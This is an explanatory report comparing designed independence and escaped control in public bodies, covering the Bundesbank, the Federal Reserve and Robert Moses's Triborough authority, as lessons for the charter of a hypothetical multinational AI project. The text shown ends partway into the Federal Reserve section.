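# Accountable independence and escaped control: central banks, public authorities and the charter of a joint AI project

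## Why governments make some bodies independent, and what it means to lose control of one

Most public bodies take their orders from an elected government. Central banks, which issue a country's money and set its short-term interest rates, are the best-known exception. In many countries, a statute lets the bank set rates without the finance minister's consent. Such a bank has *designed independence*, meaning that a law or treaty deliberately frees it from day-to-day political instruction for a stated task. A few other public bodies have gained comparable freedom that no legislature intended. This is *escaped control*, meaning that their political masters can no longer, in practice, direct them, inspect them, replace their leaders or end them. A body's political masters are the elected governments, parliaments or member states on whose behalf it acts.

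Designed independence and escaped control can look much the same to a politician, since in both cases an official declines to do what the politician wants. West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, could decline because parliament had given it that right in advance. *A State Within the State* (Berger and de Haan, 1997) describes a 1951 law that let the federal government attend meetings of the bank's council and delay a decision for eight days, but not block it. The Bundesbank Law of 1957 kept essentially the same arrangement, which parliament could have changed by a simple majority.

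Robert Moses had no such permission and did not need it. He ran New York's Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority, a public corporation funded by tolls. *The Power Broker* (Caro, 1974) describes the day Robert Wagner became mayor. Wagner swore Moses in to two city posts but not to a third, on the planning commission. Moses followed him into his office and shoved the appointment form across the desk, and Wagner "had no choice but to sign it". Wagner could legally have refused, but he lacked the political strength to do so, because Moses's authorities had long paid retainers, legal fees and insurance commissions to the people on whom a mayor's career depended.

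The difference matters to anyone who drafts a *charter*, the statute or treaty that creates a body and sets its task, powers and limits. People have begun to sketch a charter for a joint AI project, in which several states would own and oversee a single organisation that develops the most capable AI systems. No such project exists, but its founders would presumably want to keep it out of daily politics without ending up in Wagner's position. The main evidence on whether they could do so comes from older institutions.

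### The inflation problem

A government may give up a power on purpose because people won't believe its promise not to use it. Economists have worked this out most exactly for inflation, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) also gives a simpler example. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, the sensible thing is to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build these defenses, but nobody has reason to believe it, because everyone can see what it will want to do once the houses are up. So people build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. The same problem arises with patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let anyone copy it, but if people expect the government to do so, they will invent less.

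Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly may get the worse result, because nothing makes *later* policymakers consider how expectations of their decisions affect what people do now.

With inflation, the houses on the flood plain are wages and prices, which people settle on the basis of the inflation they expect. If inflation then turns out higher, unemployment falls for a while below its usual level. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, add a second attraction: surprise inflation shrinks the real value of what the government owes. By their estimate, one unexpected percentage point in 1981 was worth about $10 billion to the United States government. Inflation that everybody foresaw brings neither benefit and still does its usual damage. With their cost parameter set to 1, their formula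 is

loss = ½π² − θ(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and θ is the value of each point of surprise. A lower loss is better. The first term is the damage from inflation, which grows faster the higher inflation goes, and the second is the gain from catching people out.

The government chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. If θ = 4, each further point of inflation brings a gain of 4 and does damage about equal to the level inflation has already reached, so the government raises inflation until π = 4. People can work this out too, so they expect 4%, the surprise is zero, and the loss is ½ × 16 = 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be 0. A bare promise of zero does not work, because if people believed it, the government could inflate to 4% and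 have a loss of 8 − 16 = −8, which is better for it than the 0 it would get by keeping the promise.

Concern for its reputation may keep a government to a promise of low inflation, but not to a promise of zero. Barro and Gordon suppose that people punish a broken promise by expecting the full 4% for one period. A government that breaks a promise of zero then gains 8 now and loses 8 next period, and since it values next period less than this one, it breaks the promise. With θ = 4, a government that values the next period at 90% of the present one can credibly promise inflation of about 0.2%, while one that values it at half can promise nothing below about 1.3%. So the need for outside help depends on how much a government values the future, and a government close to an election may not value it much.

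Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to someone who does not share society's preferences. Suppose the government appoints a banker who puts half as much weight on surprises as society does, so that θ = 2 in the banker's own calculation. The banker chooses 2% inflation, people expect 2%, and society's loss by its own formula is ½ × 4 = 2, three quarters less than if the banker had used society's weight.

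| Who decides, and what people believe | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bound to zero | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Government breaks a promise people believed | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| Government free to choose, and people know it | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| Banker with half the weight on surprises | 2% | 2% | 2 |

With these numbers, a banker with no interest in surprise inflation would do even better, delivering zero inflation and zero loss. That result is an artefact of the formula, which leaves out economic shocks. Rogoff's model includes supply shocks, such as a jump in the oil price. When these shocks are large, a banker who thinks only about prices lets employment swing too widely. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

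Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that Barro and Gordon's model, though usually used to explain central bank independence, is an argument for a rule. A technical institute could carry out a rule. An independent bank is justified only if shocks call for judgement that no legislature can write down in advance. The case for independence therefore applies where a body's masters may later be tempted to abandon their own policy and the task also needs discretion. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has since drawn up more general principles for delegating to independent bodies.

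In the model, society gains if politicians lose something by interfering, even if they can still interfere. People sometimes read more into the argument than this. Debelle and Fischer cite a version of Rogoff's model by Susanne Lohmann in which the government can overrule the banker if it accepts a loss. The bank then responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones, which partly makes up for the banker caring too little about employment. An *override*, a legal power of the political masters to overrule a decision of the independent body, can thus be part of a sound design.

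### Independence to do what, and on whose word

Debelle and Fischer also draw the distinction that most later writers use. A central bank has *goal independence* if it may choose its own goal, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has *instrument independence* if it may choose the means of reaching a goal that someone else has set. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose goals were set in a contract with the government, had instrument independence only. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

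The inflation problem gives no reason to grant goal independence. Even Rogoff's banker has none on Debelle and Fischer's reading, since the government picks the goals when it picks the person. The government could also state the goal outright. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proves that, in a simple version of the model, a bank free to choose its means can eliminate the excess inflation if its target is below the socially best rate by exactly the amount of the bias. In the worked example, the government tells the bank to aim for −4%, and the bank overshoots by 4 points and delivers zero. No finance minister would issue quite that instruction, but the result shows that elected politicians can keep control of the goal and still solve the problem that led them to delegate.

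A body's independence in practice can differ from what its charter grants. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, coded the central bank laws of 72 countries on 16 variables but warned against relying on the result alone. Laws cannot settle every possible dispute between bank and government, so tradition or "power politics" fills the gaps. Even where a law is explicit, people may ignore it. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often governors lost their jobs and sent a questionnaire to specialists in 23 countries. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was the better indicator.

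Governments can get around a law that makes a body independent by choosing who runs it. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) rates how politically close central bank governors were to the government in 317 appointments across 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, using biographies, press reports and a survey of academic economists. Stronger legal protection did not bring more independent governors. Where banks had gained the freedom to set monetary policy, reforms meant to shield the governor were associated with more political appointments. The paper suggests that governments were using appointments to take back control they had given up by law. This pattern is a correlation, though it held up under several ways of building the index.

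### When a body has more freedom than its charter gives it

A body can also be more independent in practice than in law, and escaped control is a case of this. It is hard to identify, since politicians leave many bodies alone simply because they are content with them. Stronger evidence comes from a failed attempt at control. Caro reports that Franklin Roosevelt, as president and at the height of his popularity, moved against Moses to settle an old score but had to retreat when the public came out strongly in support of Moses.

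States acting together seem able to regain control of a body they created if they care enough. Busby (2011), reviewing a book by Johnson whose subtitle suggests that states are losing control to international bureaucrats, is unpersuaded because states can cut off an organisation's money, take their business to a different forum, or step in and replace the people in charge. Guzman (2012), in *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, grants that states collectively control the bodies they create, but points out that without unanimity such a body can often act on its own. The masters may thus have enough power to intervene together, but not individually. Wagner faced a similar difficulty because the people whose support he would have needed were on Moses's side.

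Historians have also objected to the portrait of Moses himself. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (Ballon and Jackson, 2015) describes him as powerful but "not omnipotent". He depended on federal money and followed federal priorities, trimmed projects to placate objectors more often than his reputation suggests, and lost outright over Washington Square Park. In 1968 he lost his chairmanship. These are good reasons to treat escaped control as a matter of degree and as something that can end, but they are weaker evidence that New York's elected officials controlled him before 1968.

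### Six questions

Governments think about how to keep control of a new organisation when they found it. Duck of Minerva's *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations* lists vetoes, oversight meetings and control of financing among the devices they try to build into international bodies, in the hope of steering, monitoring or reversing the staff's work later. Six questions cover these devices and the others that matter for the comparison.

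- Who sets the goal? Outsiders can judge a body only against a goal that it did not write for itself. A body that chooses its own can always report success.
- Who appoints and removes the leaders? Charters often protect leaders by *for-cause removal*, a rule that an office-holder may be dismissed only for a good reason, such as misconduct, and not for disagreement over policy. The rule shields a governor from a president who wants cheap money before an election. It equally shields an entrenched one from a president who has sound worries and no proof.
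- Who controls the money? A body that needs a yearly grant has to explain itself every year, and one with its own income does not. Yet a government could also use a yearly grant to squeeze a central bank into cutting interest rates, so a separate income turns up in good designs as well as bad ones.
- Who can inspect? Masters who cannot see what a body does will not know when to use their other powers. Courts treated the records of New York's authorities like those of private corporations, Caro writes, and so even people who doubted Moses had no facts with which to test his claims.
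- Who can overrule? An override lets the masters correct a single decision without dismissing anyone or rewriting the law. What matters is whether they can use it at a price they would actually pay.
- Who can change or end the charter? This is the last resort, and a legislature can sign it away. In the statute that the New York State Senate publishes as *Agreement of the state*, the state pledges to Triborough's bondholders that it will not "limit or alter" the authority's rights to run its project and collect tolls until it has paid them in full. Such a promise is a *bond covenant*: a promise to lenders, written into a loan contract, that can restrict what a later government may do to the borrower.

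The index that Cukierman and colleagues built overlaps only partly with this list. It covers the bank's objectives, the appointment and dismissal of its governor, and who has the final word in a conflict. Its financial variables mostly measure how much the bank may lend to the government, not where the bank gets its own income. None of the 16 variables covers inspection or the power to amend the charter. That omission is reasonable for researchers who want to know whether politicians can force a bank to print money, but it means that a well-supervised bank and one that nobody checks can both score high.

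### The seven cases

This report compares seven cases, two of them pairs, which differ in their legal independence and in whether governments kept control of them. The Bundesbank, the United States Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank have strong legal independence, and on most accounts governments kept control of them, though Berger and de Haan quote the former chancellor Helmut Schmidt likening the Bundesbank to a state within the state. For the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada, the government has a role in setting their goals and can openly overrule them. Triborough and Lebanon's central bank, the Banque du Liban, had legal independence and escaped government control.

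The other two had no legal independence. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American naval reactor programme and J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation, both from inside ordinary government departments and under superiors who had the right to give them orders. Eugene Lewis studied both men alongside Moses in his 1980 book *Public Entrepreneurship* (reviewed in Woll 1981).

The cases were chosen for contrast, so they don't show how often governments lose control of a body. They can still test simple explanations. Legal independence, for example, can't explain every loss of control, because Hoover had none and his superiors still had trouble controlling him.

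## The Bundesbank: strong independence resting on an ordinary law

For forty years a simple majority in parliament could have ended the Bundesbank's independence, but no such majority ever formed. The bank also owed parliament no account of its decisions. It therefore lacked two safeguards often recommended for independent bodies, a charter that is hard to change, to protect the body itself, and a duty to report, to protect everyone else. Governments did, however, defeat the bank on some very large questions.

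### How an Allied design survived

The Western Allies made the bank independent, and German politicians later failed to reverse this. Marx (2024), in *Die Deutsche Bundesbank in der Globalsteuerung*, recounts that Hitler dismissed the directors of the old Reichsbank in 1939, after they had warned him about his spending, and ended its autonomy by law. The Allies wound up the Reichsbank and in March 1948 created the Bank deutscher Länder, modelled on the US Federal Reserve. Central banks in the *Länder*, the German states, held its assets, cast most of the votes and shared the profits. It became the Bundesbank in 1957.

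An Allied commission could veto the new bank's decisions but never did (Kennedy 1998, *The Bundesbank*). Berger and de Haan argue that this formal subjection to the Allies shielded the bank from the new federal government. The bank was not accountable to that government when it pressed for easier money during the balance-of-payments crisis of 1950–51.

In 1951 the Allies prepared to give up their veto, and the finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, tried to take it over. His ministry's draft replaced the words "Allied Banking Commission" with "Federal Government", as Marx reports. Schäffer wanted to make the bank finance job-creation programmes, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer at first supported him. According to Kennedy, Schäffer also proposed that a parliamentary committee should oversee the bank.

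The bank's council protested strongly, but on Berger and de Haan's account the dispute over federalism did more to stop him than the principle of independence. A growing number of lawyers thought that a central bank controlled by the states was incompatible with the new constitution. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, wanted an independent bank, and he and the bank's directors allied with politicians who wanted a more centralised one. Nobody could settle the constitutional question quickly, so parliament passed a temporary law. It gave the federal government a fifth of the profits and the right to delay a decision for eight days, and left everything else to a permanent law.

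Adenauer tested the stopgap before parliament replaced it. The bank began raising interest rates in 1955, while his coalition was preparing to increase spending to win re-election. When he tried to intervene that November, the bank's president, Wilhelm Vocke, told him that credit policy was the council's business and that ministers were welcome to attend its meetings. In March 1956 the government used its power of delay for the first time, but the council raised the rate anyway, by a unanimous vote. It did so again in May, with Erhard and Schäffer at the meeting supporting the rise. Schäffer had changed sides because he had saved almost 4% of GDP for rearmament and wanted to keep that money out of the election campaign.

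On 23 May Adenauer told a meeting of industrialists in Cologne's Gürzenich hall that the rise had fallen on the economy like a guillotine, and he promised to discipline the bank and both ministers. Almost every newspaper, the financial sector and even small-business groups took the bank's side. Adenauer had given in by the end of the month.

Berger and de Haan suggest that he benefited from the defeat. He could blame the bank and the ministers for unpopular measures. He also thought he might lose the next election, which gave him a reason to keep checks that would bind his successor.

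Adenauer settled for more influence over who ran the bank. The Act of 1957 let the federal government nominate the president and the directorate, the executive board in Frankfurt. He promptly replaced Vocke with Karl Blessing, whom people thought closer to industry. But Blessing announced that he would pursue the same objectives as his predecessors, and by August 1959 newspapers were reporting that the government already regretted the choice.

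### What the Act provided

The constitution required a central bank but left its degree of independence to ordinary legislation. The Act answered the six questions as follows.

| Question | Position under the Act of 1957 |
|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Parliament, in the words "safeguarding the currency", with no figure attached |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | The federal government nominates the directorate; the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, nominates the heads of the state central banks. Terms normally last eight years |
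| Who controls the money? | The bank lives on its own earnings, and its profits go to the federal government |
| Who can inspect? | Ministers may attend council meetings; parliament has no right to a report |
| Who can overrule? | Nobody on interest rates, though the government can delay a decision by two weeks; the government decides the exchange rate |
| Who can change or end the charter? | Parliament, by a simple majority |

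The goal left the bank more freedom than the table suggests. Under fixed exchange rates, keeping prices steady at home and keeping the mark's value steady abroad could require opposite policies, and the Act did not rank the two aims. Kennedy quotes a legal commentary which concludes that it was up to the bank to decide what protecting the currency required. In practice the bank worked with its own estimate of "unavoidable" inflation. So it had some goal independence, although parliament had set the general aim.

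The Bundesbank took no instructions from ministers. It had to support the government's general economic policy, but only as far as this was compatible with its own task. When the two conflicted, the bank made the first judgement about how far this duty went.

Ministers could also propose motions in the council but could not vote. The Bundesbank (1957) explained the new Act in its monthly report and pointed out that the council could decide as it liked after the two weeks were up. In its view, the delay was meant to allow time for a thorough exchange of views. Berger and de Haan add that people did not consider the extension from eight days to fourteen very important.

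The Bundesbank had no formal duty to report to parliament, and its president did not have to answer there for his policy. Its council met in private and kept its minutes closed for thirty years. The bank therefore does not fit the usual model, in which a body earns its independence by explaining itself to elected representatives. It published a good deal, including monthly reports and press releases after council meetings, but it chose what to explain. Government ministers were best placed to scrutinise the bank because they could attend council discussions, but the bank was free to refuse their government's wishes.

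### The conflicts of the 1960s

Berger and de Haan asked why nobody had changed this law. Governments may have been content with the bargain, or they may have got their way whatever the Act said and so had no reason to amend it. In the second case, the bank's independence would have existed mainly on paper.

To find out, they reconstructed clashes between the bank and the government, concentrating on little-known cases for which they could read the council's minutes. The thirty-year wait for minutes from the 1960s had only recently ended. They compared what ministers had asked for with how the council then voted on the discount rate, the rate at which the Bundesbank lent to other banks.

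| Date | What the government wanted | What the council did |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | No rise for the time being | Raised the rate from 3% to 3.5%, with four abstentions |
| August 1965 | Warned that a rise would make borrowing dearer | Raised it to 4%, by ten votes to nine |
| January 1967 | Easier money, as the new chancellor had demanded on taking office | Cut it from 5% to 4.5% |
| February 1967 | A cut of three quarters of a point | Cut it by half a point; only two members backed the minister's figure |

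In January 1965 the economics minister came to the council. He feared a higher rate would strengthen parliamentary opposition to one of his tax bills, but he said the government would not use its power of delay if the council went ahead. By May 1966 the council was unanimous, and it raised the rate to 5%.

Berger and de Haan conclude that the bank always got its way in conflicts over interest rates, and often did over exchange rates, where the government had the legal right to decide. They also stress that both sides were divided internally. A council majority could usually find an ally in the cabinet, as it had in 1956.

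"Always" is a strong word for a handful of conflicts, which the authors chose partly because the records were available. Votes also don't show how far members had already adjusted to what Bonn would tolerate. The authors think the government's opposition may have swayed some members in August 1965. In January 1967 most of the council agreed that without at least a small cut the bank might get all the blame for the recession. Researchers they cite disagree about how independent the bank was in practice. Frey and Schneider concluded in 1981 that it often gave in, while Berger and Woitek found no sign that it timed its policy to suit elections or parties. Still, the minutes seem to rule out that the bank simply did what ministers asked.

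### "A state within the state"

In a 1996 newspaper article, Helmut Schmidt charged that the Bundesbank resembled a state within the state. Two governments had fallen after quarrelling with the bank, which gave his charge some force.

Erhard, by then chancellor, lost office in late 1966 after a period of high interest rates and the start of a recession. Karl Schiller, economics minister in the next government, told parliament in 1969 that the Bundesbank had really brought Erhard down, and one of Erhard's own former ministers agreed. In Marx's account, the bank was one cause among several. Erhard had been losing authority in his own party, and his coalition partners left after rejecting tax rises to close a budget gap.

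Schmidt had been through something similar as chancellor. In February 1981, while he was trying to stimulate the economy, the bank raised its rate for short-term loans from 9% to 12%. Its officials also rebuked the trade unions over wages and pointed out that nuclear energy would be cheaper, a view that was unpopular with Schmidt's Social Democrats and had little to do with the money supply. Schmidt tried to get round the bank by borrowing through a state credit agency. His coalition partners, who shared the bank's worries about the deficit, left him in 1982. Kennedy concludes that the bank would intervene in matters that belonged to the government when it faced a weak opponent and expected to win.

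The bank had given its reply before Schmidt's article, when newspapers asked after Erhard's fall whether an independent institution should be able to topple an elected government. Blessing played down the bank's political role, pointed to its legal duty to cooperate with the government and denied that it was a state within the state. This reply isn't very convincing on its own, since the bank largely decided for itself what the duty required. A better one would have pointed to the limits on the bank's powers and the power others had over it.

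### What held the bank back

The bank had few instruments. It could change its two lending rates, buy and sell securities, and vary the reserves that commercial banks had to keep with it. It could not tax or spend, and the cabinet set the exchange rate. In March 1961 the cabinet raised the fixed value of the mark by 5%, a step the bank had long resisted. Kennedy treats this as a plain defeat for the bank. Berger and de Haan, drawing on a 1977 essay by Otmar Emminger, one of the bank's directors at the time, think that the bank had changed its mind and, by lowering interest rates, forced the government to revalue.

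A dispute over credit ceilings shows how the bank could be kept to those few instruments. In April 1966 the council voted sixteen to two to ask for the power to cap the growth of bank lending. The government was willing to include this power in a new law on economic stability, but the bank could use it only after ministers had declared the economy out of balance and authorised the bank to act. Blessing wrote to Schiller that this condition would be the first express restriction of the bank's autonomy. Marx shows that the bank gave up the power rather than accept it on these terms, and parliament dropped the clause.

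When the idea returned in 1970, council members recalled that it would have meant amending the Bundesbank Act, which the bank did not want. They considered an informal agreement with the commercial banks instead. Both episodes support the view that an easily amended law can discipline an independent body. The bank needed parliament's help to gain new powers but was wary of asking because parliament might attach conditions. The informal agreement points to a weakness in this discipline, since a body that fears its legislature may try to extend its powers without a law.

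Split appointments made it hard for anyone, including the president, to capture the council. The heads of the state banks initially outnumbered the directorate, and Adenauer chose not to enlarge the directorate enough to give it a majority, though the law allowed him to. The president could also be outvoted. In May 1971, President Karl Klasen wanted to keep the mark at its existing value, but a majority of the council sided with Schiller, who wanted it to rise. Robert Moses faced no comparable constraint within his own authority.

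The clearest threat to the Act itself dates from 1978. Schmidt and the French president were planning the European Monetary System, which would hold European currencies within narrow bands. The Bundesbank feared that it would have to create large quantities of marks to prop up weaker currencies. According to a history that Berger and de Haan cite, Schmidt visited the council and warned that he might propose changing the bank's independent status if it opposed him. In the compromise that followed, Schmidt got his system and the bank got more freedom to decide when to intervene.

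It is hard to say how much Schmidt's threat contributed, but it was at least plausible. As *The Bundesbank's Reaction To Policy Conflicts* points out, the government's majority could in principle have removed the bank's independence at any time. The treaty that later created the European Central Bank gave no single government that option.

The bank's popularity made such threats expensive to carry out. In a 1968 poll that Kennedy cites, half of Germans viewed the bank positively and 9% negatively, against 33% and 25% for the federal government. Berger and de Haan report a later survey that measured trust on a scale of 3:

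| Institution | Trust score |
|---|---|
| Federal Constitutional Court | 2.2 |
| Bundesbank | 2.1 |
| Lower house of parliament | 0.9 |
| Federal government | 0.6 |

A government that wanted to curb the bank would thus have had to persuade voters who trusted the bank far more than they trusted the government. This trust protected the bank as much as it restrained it. Kennedy traces the public's support to the memory of two ruinous inflations and to the bank's record of keeping prices fairly steady. The public could withdraw that support if the bank let inflation run. The risk of losing support probably did less to restrain the bank from being too strict, although the council's worry in 1967 about being blamed for a recession suggests that it had some effect.

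Whether the Bundesbank had escaped control depends more on whether a determined government could still win a dispute with it than on how popular it was. Popularity alone can't settle the question, because public support also protected Robert Moses when Roosevelt tried to remove him.

### Defeat in 1990, victory in 1997

On 6 February 1990 the Bundesbank's president, Karl Otto Pöhl, told reporters in East Berlin that a monetary union between the two German states would be premature. By that evening Chancellor Helmut Kohl had decided to offer one. Kohl had spoken to Pöhl at length the day before, but he announced the offer to the press without trying to tell Pöhl. Kohl believed the chance of reunification might not last, and he wanted his party to win the East German election in March.

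The bank and the government then argued about the rate at which East Germans could exchange their money. The bank wanted to give one western mark for two eastern ones, while the government preferred one for one. Wages converted at one for one, as did the first 4,000 marks of most adults' savings, and savings above that converted at two eastern marks for one western. Kohl also disregarded the bank's views when he set up a fund to rebuild the eastern economy, and Pöhl later said that he probably should have resigned over it.

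Kreditwesen (2015), apparently a recollection by Theo Waigel, the finance minister at the time, gives a milder account. In this account, the bank's leaders were closely involved in the negotiations, and the overall rate was 1.81 to one, not far from their proposal. It adds that the council deliberately made no proposal on wages, because any rate other than one for one would have been a social catastrophe. A finance minister has an obvious interest in remembering the negotiations as harmonious, but the overall rate does suggest that the bank lost more on the timing than on the terms for savings.

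Kohl did not need to amend the Bundesbank Act to prevail, because the decision to extend the currency to East Germany was political and reunification mattered more to voters than monetary caution. The bank kept control of its own instruments, and it held its discount rate between 6% and 8.75% from 1990 to 1992 to counter the inflation it expected from the government's borrowing.

Waigel was less successful in 1997, when he tried to change the Act itself. Germany needed a deficit below 3% of GDP that year to qualify for the euro. According to Business Standard, he flew to Frankfurt on 15 May with a plan to revalue the bank's 95 million ounces of gold and use part of the roughly DM40 billion profit to improve the public accounts. The Bundesbank (1997) objected publicly that the plan could interfere with the preparation of its balance sheet and so infringe its independence. It also warned that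 people might lose confidence in the future European currency.

Waigel denied any infringement, and at the end of May his coalition still had the votes to pass the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Fiscal Furor Tarnishes Hope for European Currency*. The bank's main leverage was that it could withhold the money until the year in which he needed it was over. But the majority soon fell apart. The Independent reported that two members of parliament had switched to the bank's side and that dozens more had told their whips not to rely on them. With a no-confidence motion due the next day, Waigel accepted a compromise under which the bank would revalue the gold in 1997 but pay out only in 1998.

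Even this lasted only until 19 June, when he and the bank's president, Hans Tietmeyer, agreed that the bank would revalue its foreign currency that year but not its gold for the time being, as Junge Welt's *Waigel einigt sich mit Tietmeyer* (1997) reported. According to the recollection in Kreditwesen, the idea of a revaluation had originally come from the Bundesbank. If so, the quarrel was mainly about who would decide when it happened and what became of the money.

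The gold dispute shows how hard it can be in practice to win a simple majority. Waigel's coalition had enough seats, but its members would not vote against a trusted bank over one year's accounts. They could see what both sides wanted and were free to choose between them, whereas Mayor Wagner had faced opposition from people whose income depended on Moses.

Parliament amended the Act that December to make the bank more independent. The Bundesbank (1998) explained that the rules for joining the euro required Germany to abolish the government's power to delay the bank's decisions and to raise the minimum term of the bank's leaders from two years to five.

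## The Federal Reserve: long terms, its own income and a contested removal rule

Unlike the Bundesbank, the Federal Reserve has to account for itself to the legislature. Congress sets its goals, requires it to report twice a year and lets auditors examine its books. Congress also limited the president's power over the Fed's leaders, who by statute can be removed only "for cause". No president tested the meaning of those words for 111 years, until Donald Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor, in August 2025. The Supreme Court ruled on the attempt in June 2026, and Trump has since begun another.

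### Seven governors, twelve banks and their own money

Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 and restructured it in 1933 and 1935. Its lower layer is twelve regional banks, each owned by commercial banks in its area. The Board of Governors in Washington sits above them and has seven members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and one term ends every two years, so a president can normally expect to fill two of the seven seats in four years. But governors often leave early. Cook joined in 2022 to finish the last two years of another governor's term, then received a full term that runs until 2038.

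The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. The Board's governors vote on it alongside five of the twelve regional bank presidents. The president of the New York bank always has a vote, and the other eleven take turns holding the remaining four. Each regional bank's directors choose its president with the Board's approval, so no politician appoints the presidents.

This is a weaker version of the split appointments that made the Bundesbank's council hard to capture. The governors hold seven of the twelve votes. Dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas also lists suspending or removing officers of the regional banks among the powers the Board has had since 1913. A president with four loyal governors would have a majority on the Board and a good deal of leverage over the five voters who are not governors.

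The Fed also funds itself, and Congress does not vote on its spending. It earns interest on the government bonds and mortgage securities it holds, and the Board charges its costs to the regional banks. What is left goes to the Treasury, which received more than $100 billion in 2021. From late 2022 the Fed lost money because it paid banks more interest on their deposits than its holdings earned. An ordinary agency would have had to ask Congress for help, but the Fed stopped its payments to the Treasury and set the shortfall, which passed $200 billion, against future profits.

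Congress has nevertheless kept its power over this income. In 2010 it required the Fed to fund a new consumer protection agency, and in 2015 it took about $19 billion from the Fed's surplus to help pay for roads. By contrast, promises to lenders kept the legislature from controlling Triborough's toll income.

Congress can rewrite or repeal the Fed's charter by ordinary law, though a president may veto the change. Two earlier national banks had charters with end dates, and neither charter was renewed. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, and Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's charter in 1832. An end date thus allowed one determined opponent to end the bank by blocking renewal. The 1913 charters of the Fed's regional banks also ran for twenty years, but Congress removed the limit in 1927, so abolishing the Fed now requires enough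 votes to pass a law.

### Reporting duties, added one at a time

The Fed's freedom to set interest rates dates in practice from 1951. During the Second World War it had held down the interest on government debt to reduce the cost of the war, and afterwards the Treasury wanted this to continue. Prices rose fast once the Korean War began, and Fed officials objected to continuing the policy. In January 1951 President Truman met the whole Open Market Committee, and the White House then announced that the committee had promised to keep supporting the government's bonds. Marriner Eccles, a Fed governor, gave newspapers the Fed's record of the meeting, which contained no such promise.

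On 4 March the Treasury and the Fed announced an "accord", a short joint statement and not a law, that ended the support. Truman then made the Treasury's negotiator, William McChesney Martin, chair of the Fed, and Martin proved as independent as Karl Blessing later would at the Bundesbank.

The accord settled who chose interest rates, but not what goals the choice should serve or who could ask the Fed to explain it. Congress addressed both questions in the 1970s, when inflation was high. In 1975 it passed a resolution asking Fed officials to attend regular hearings. The Federal Reserve Reform Act of 1977 then required the Fed to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. It also gave the Senate a separate vote on who would chair the Board.

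None of these goals had a numerical target. The Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation, and it also decides how to weigh stable prices against employment. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, it has instrument independence and a fair amount of goal independence, much as the Bundesbank did.

In 1978 Congress required the Federal Reserve to report twice a year, in writing and in testimony before committees of both houses. The requirement lapsed in 2000 under a general law meant to end outdated reports, and Congress restored it the same year.

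Another law of 1978 let Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, examine the Fed but not its monetary policy. They may review how it supervises banks or runs the payment system, for example, but not its decisions on interest rates, its dealings with foreign central banks or the discussions behind either. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress ordered a one-off audit of the Fed's emergency loans. It also let the auditors check the controls on the Fed's lending and securities trading, but still not judge the policy behind them. The House of Representatives passed bills to lift the ban on auditing monetary policy in 2012 and 2014, and the Senate blocked a similar bill in 2016.

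Supporters of those bills say that auditors cannot examine the Fed's most important decisions. Fed officials reply that an audit of last month's rate decision could be used to put pressure on next month's. This concern has some merit, since a body that expects criticism from those who fund it may adjust its decisions to avoid it. But the Fed's income does not depend on Congress, and the concern justifies delaying audits rather than banning them permanently. The Fed already delays access to its sensitive records.

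| What the Fed publishes | When |
|---|---|
| The interest-rate decision, with each member's vote | The same day |
| A summary of its assets and debts | Every week |
| Minutes of the rate-setting meeting | After three weeks |
| Names of banks that borrowed from its regular lending facility | After about two years |
| Full transcripts of the meetings | After about five years |

Much of this is recent. Before 1994 the Fed did not announce its rate changes, and traders had to infer them from its dealings in the market. In 1993 a House committee pressed the Fed about its records and learned that staff had been keeping the transcripts since the 1970s. By then Congress had held regular hearings on monetary policy for almost two decades without knowing that the transcripts, the best evidence, existed. Even so, the Fed's five-year delay in releasing them is much shorter than the Bundesbank's thirty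 years.

| Question | Position under the Federal Reserve Act and related laws |
|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Congress, in general words with no figures attached |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | The president nominates and the Senate confirms the governors; the president may remove one "for cause". The regional banks choose their own presidents, with the Board's approval |
| Who controls the money? | The Fed lives on its own earnings, and its profits go to the Treasury |
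| Who can inspect? | Congress, through hearings and two reports a year, and its auditors, except on monetary policy |
| Who can overrule? | Nobody, short of a new law |
| Who can change or end the charter? | Congress, by an ordinary law that the president may veto |

A president who wants lower interest rates therefore has few lawful ways to get them. Apart from persuasion and waiting for vacancies, the main one is to remove Federal Reserve governors.

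### What "for cause" requires

The case against Cook, who denies fraud, concerns two mortgages from 2021, the year before she joined the Board. According to Thomas's account of the accusation, she borrowed $203,000 to buy a property in Michigan and, fourteen days later, $540,000 to buy one in Georgia. Both times she stated that the property would be her main home for a year. Lenders often charge less for a main home, and knowingly making a false statement can be a crime.

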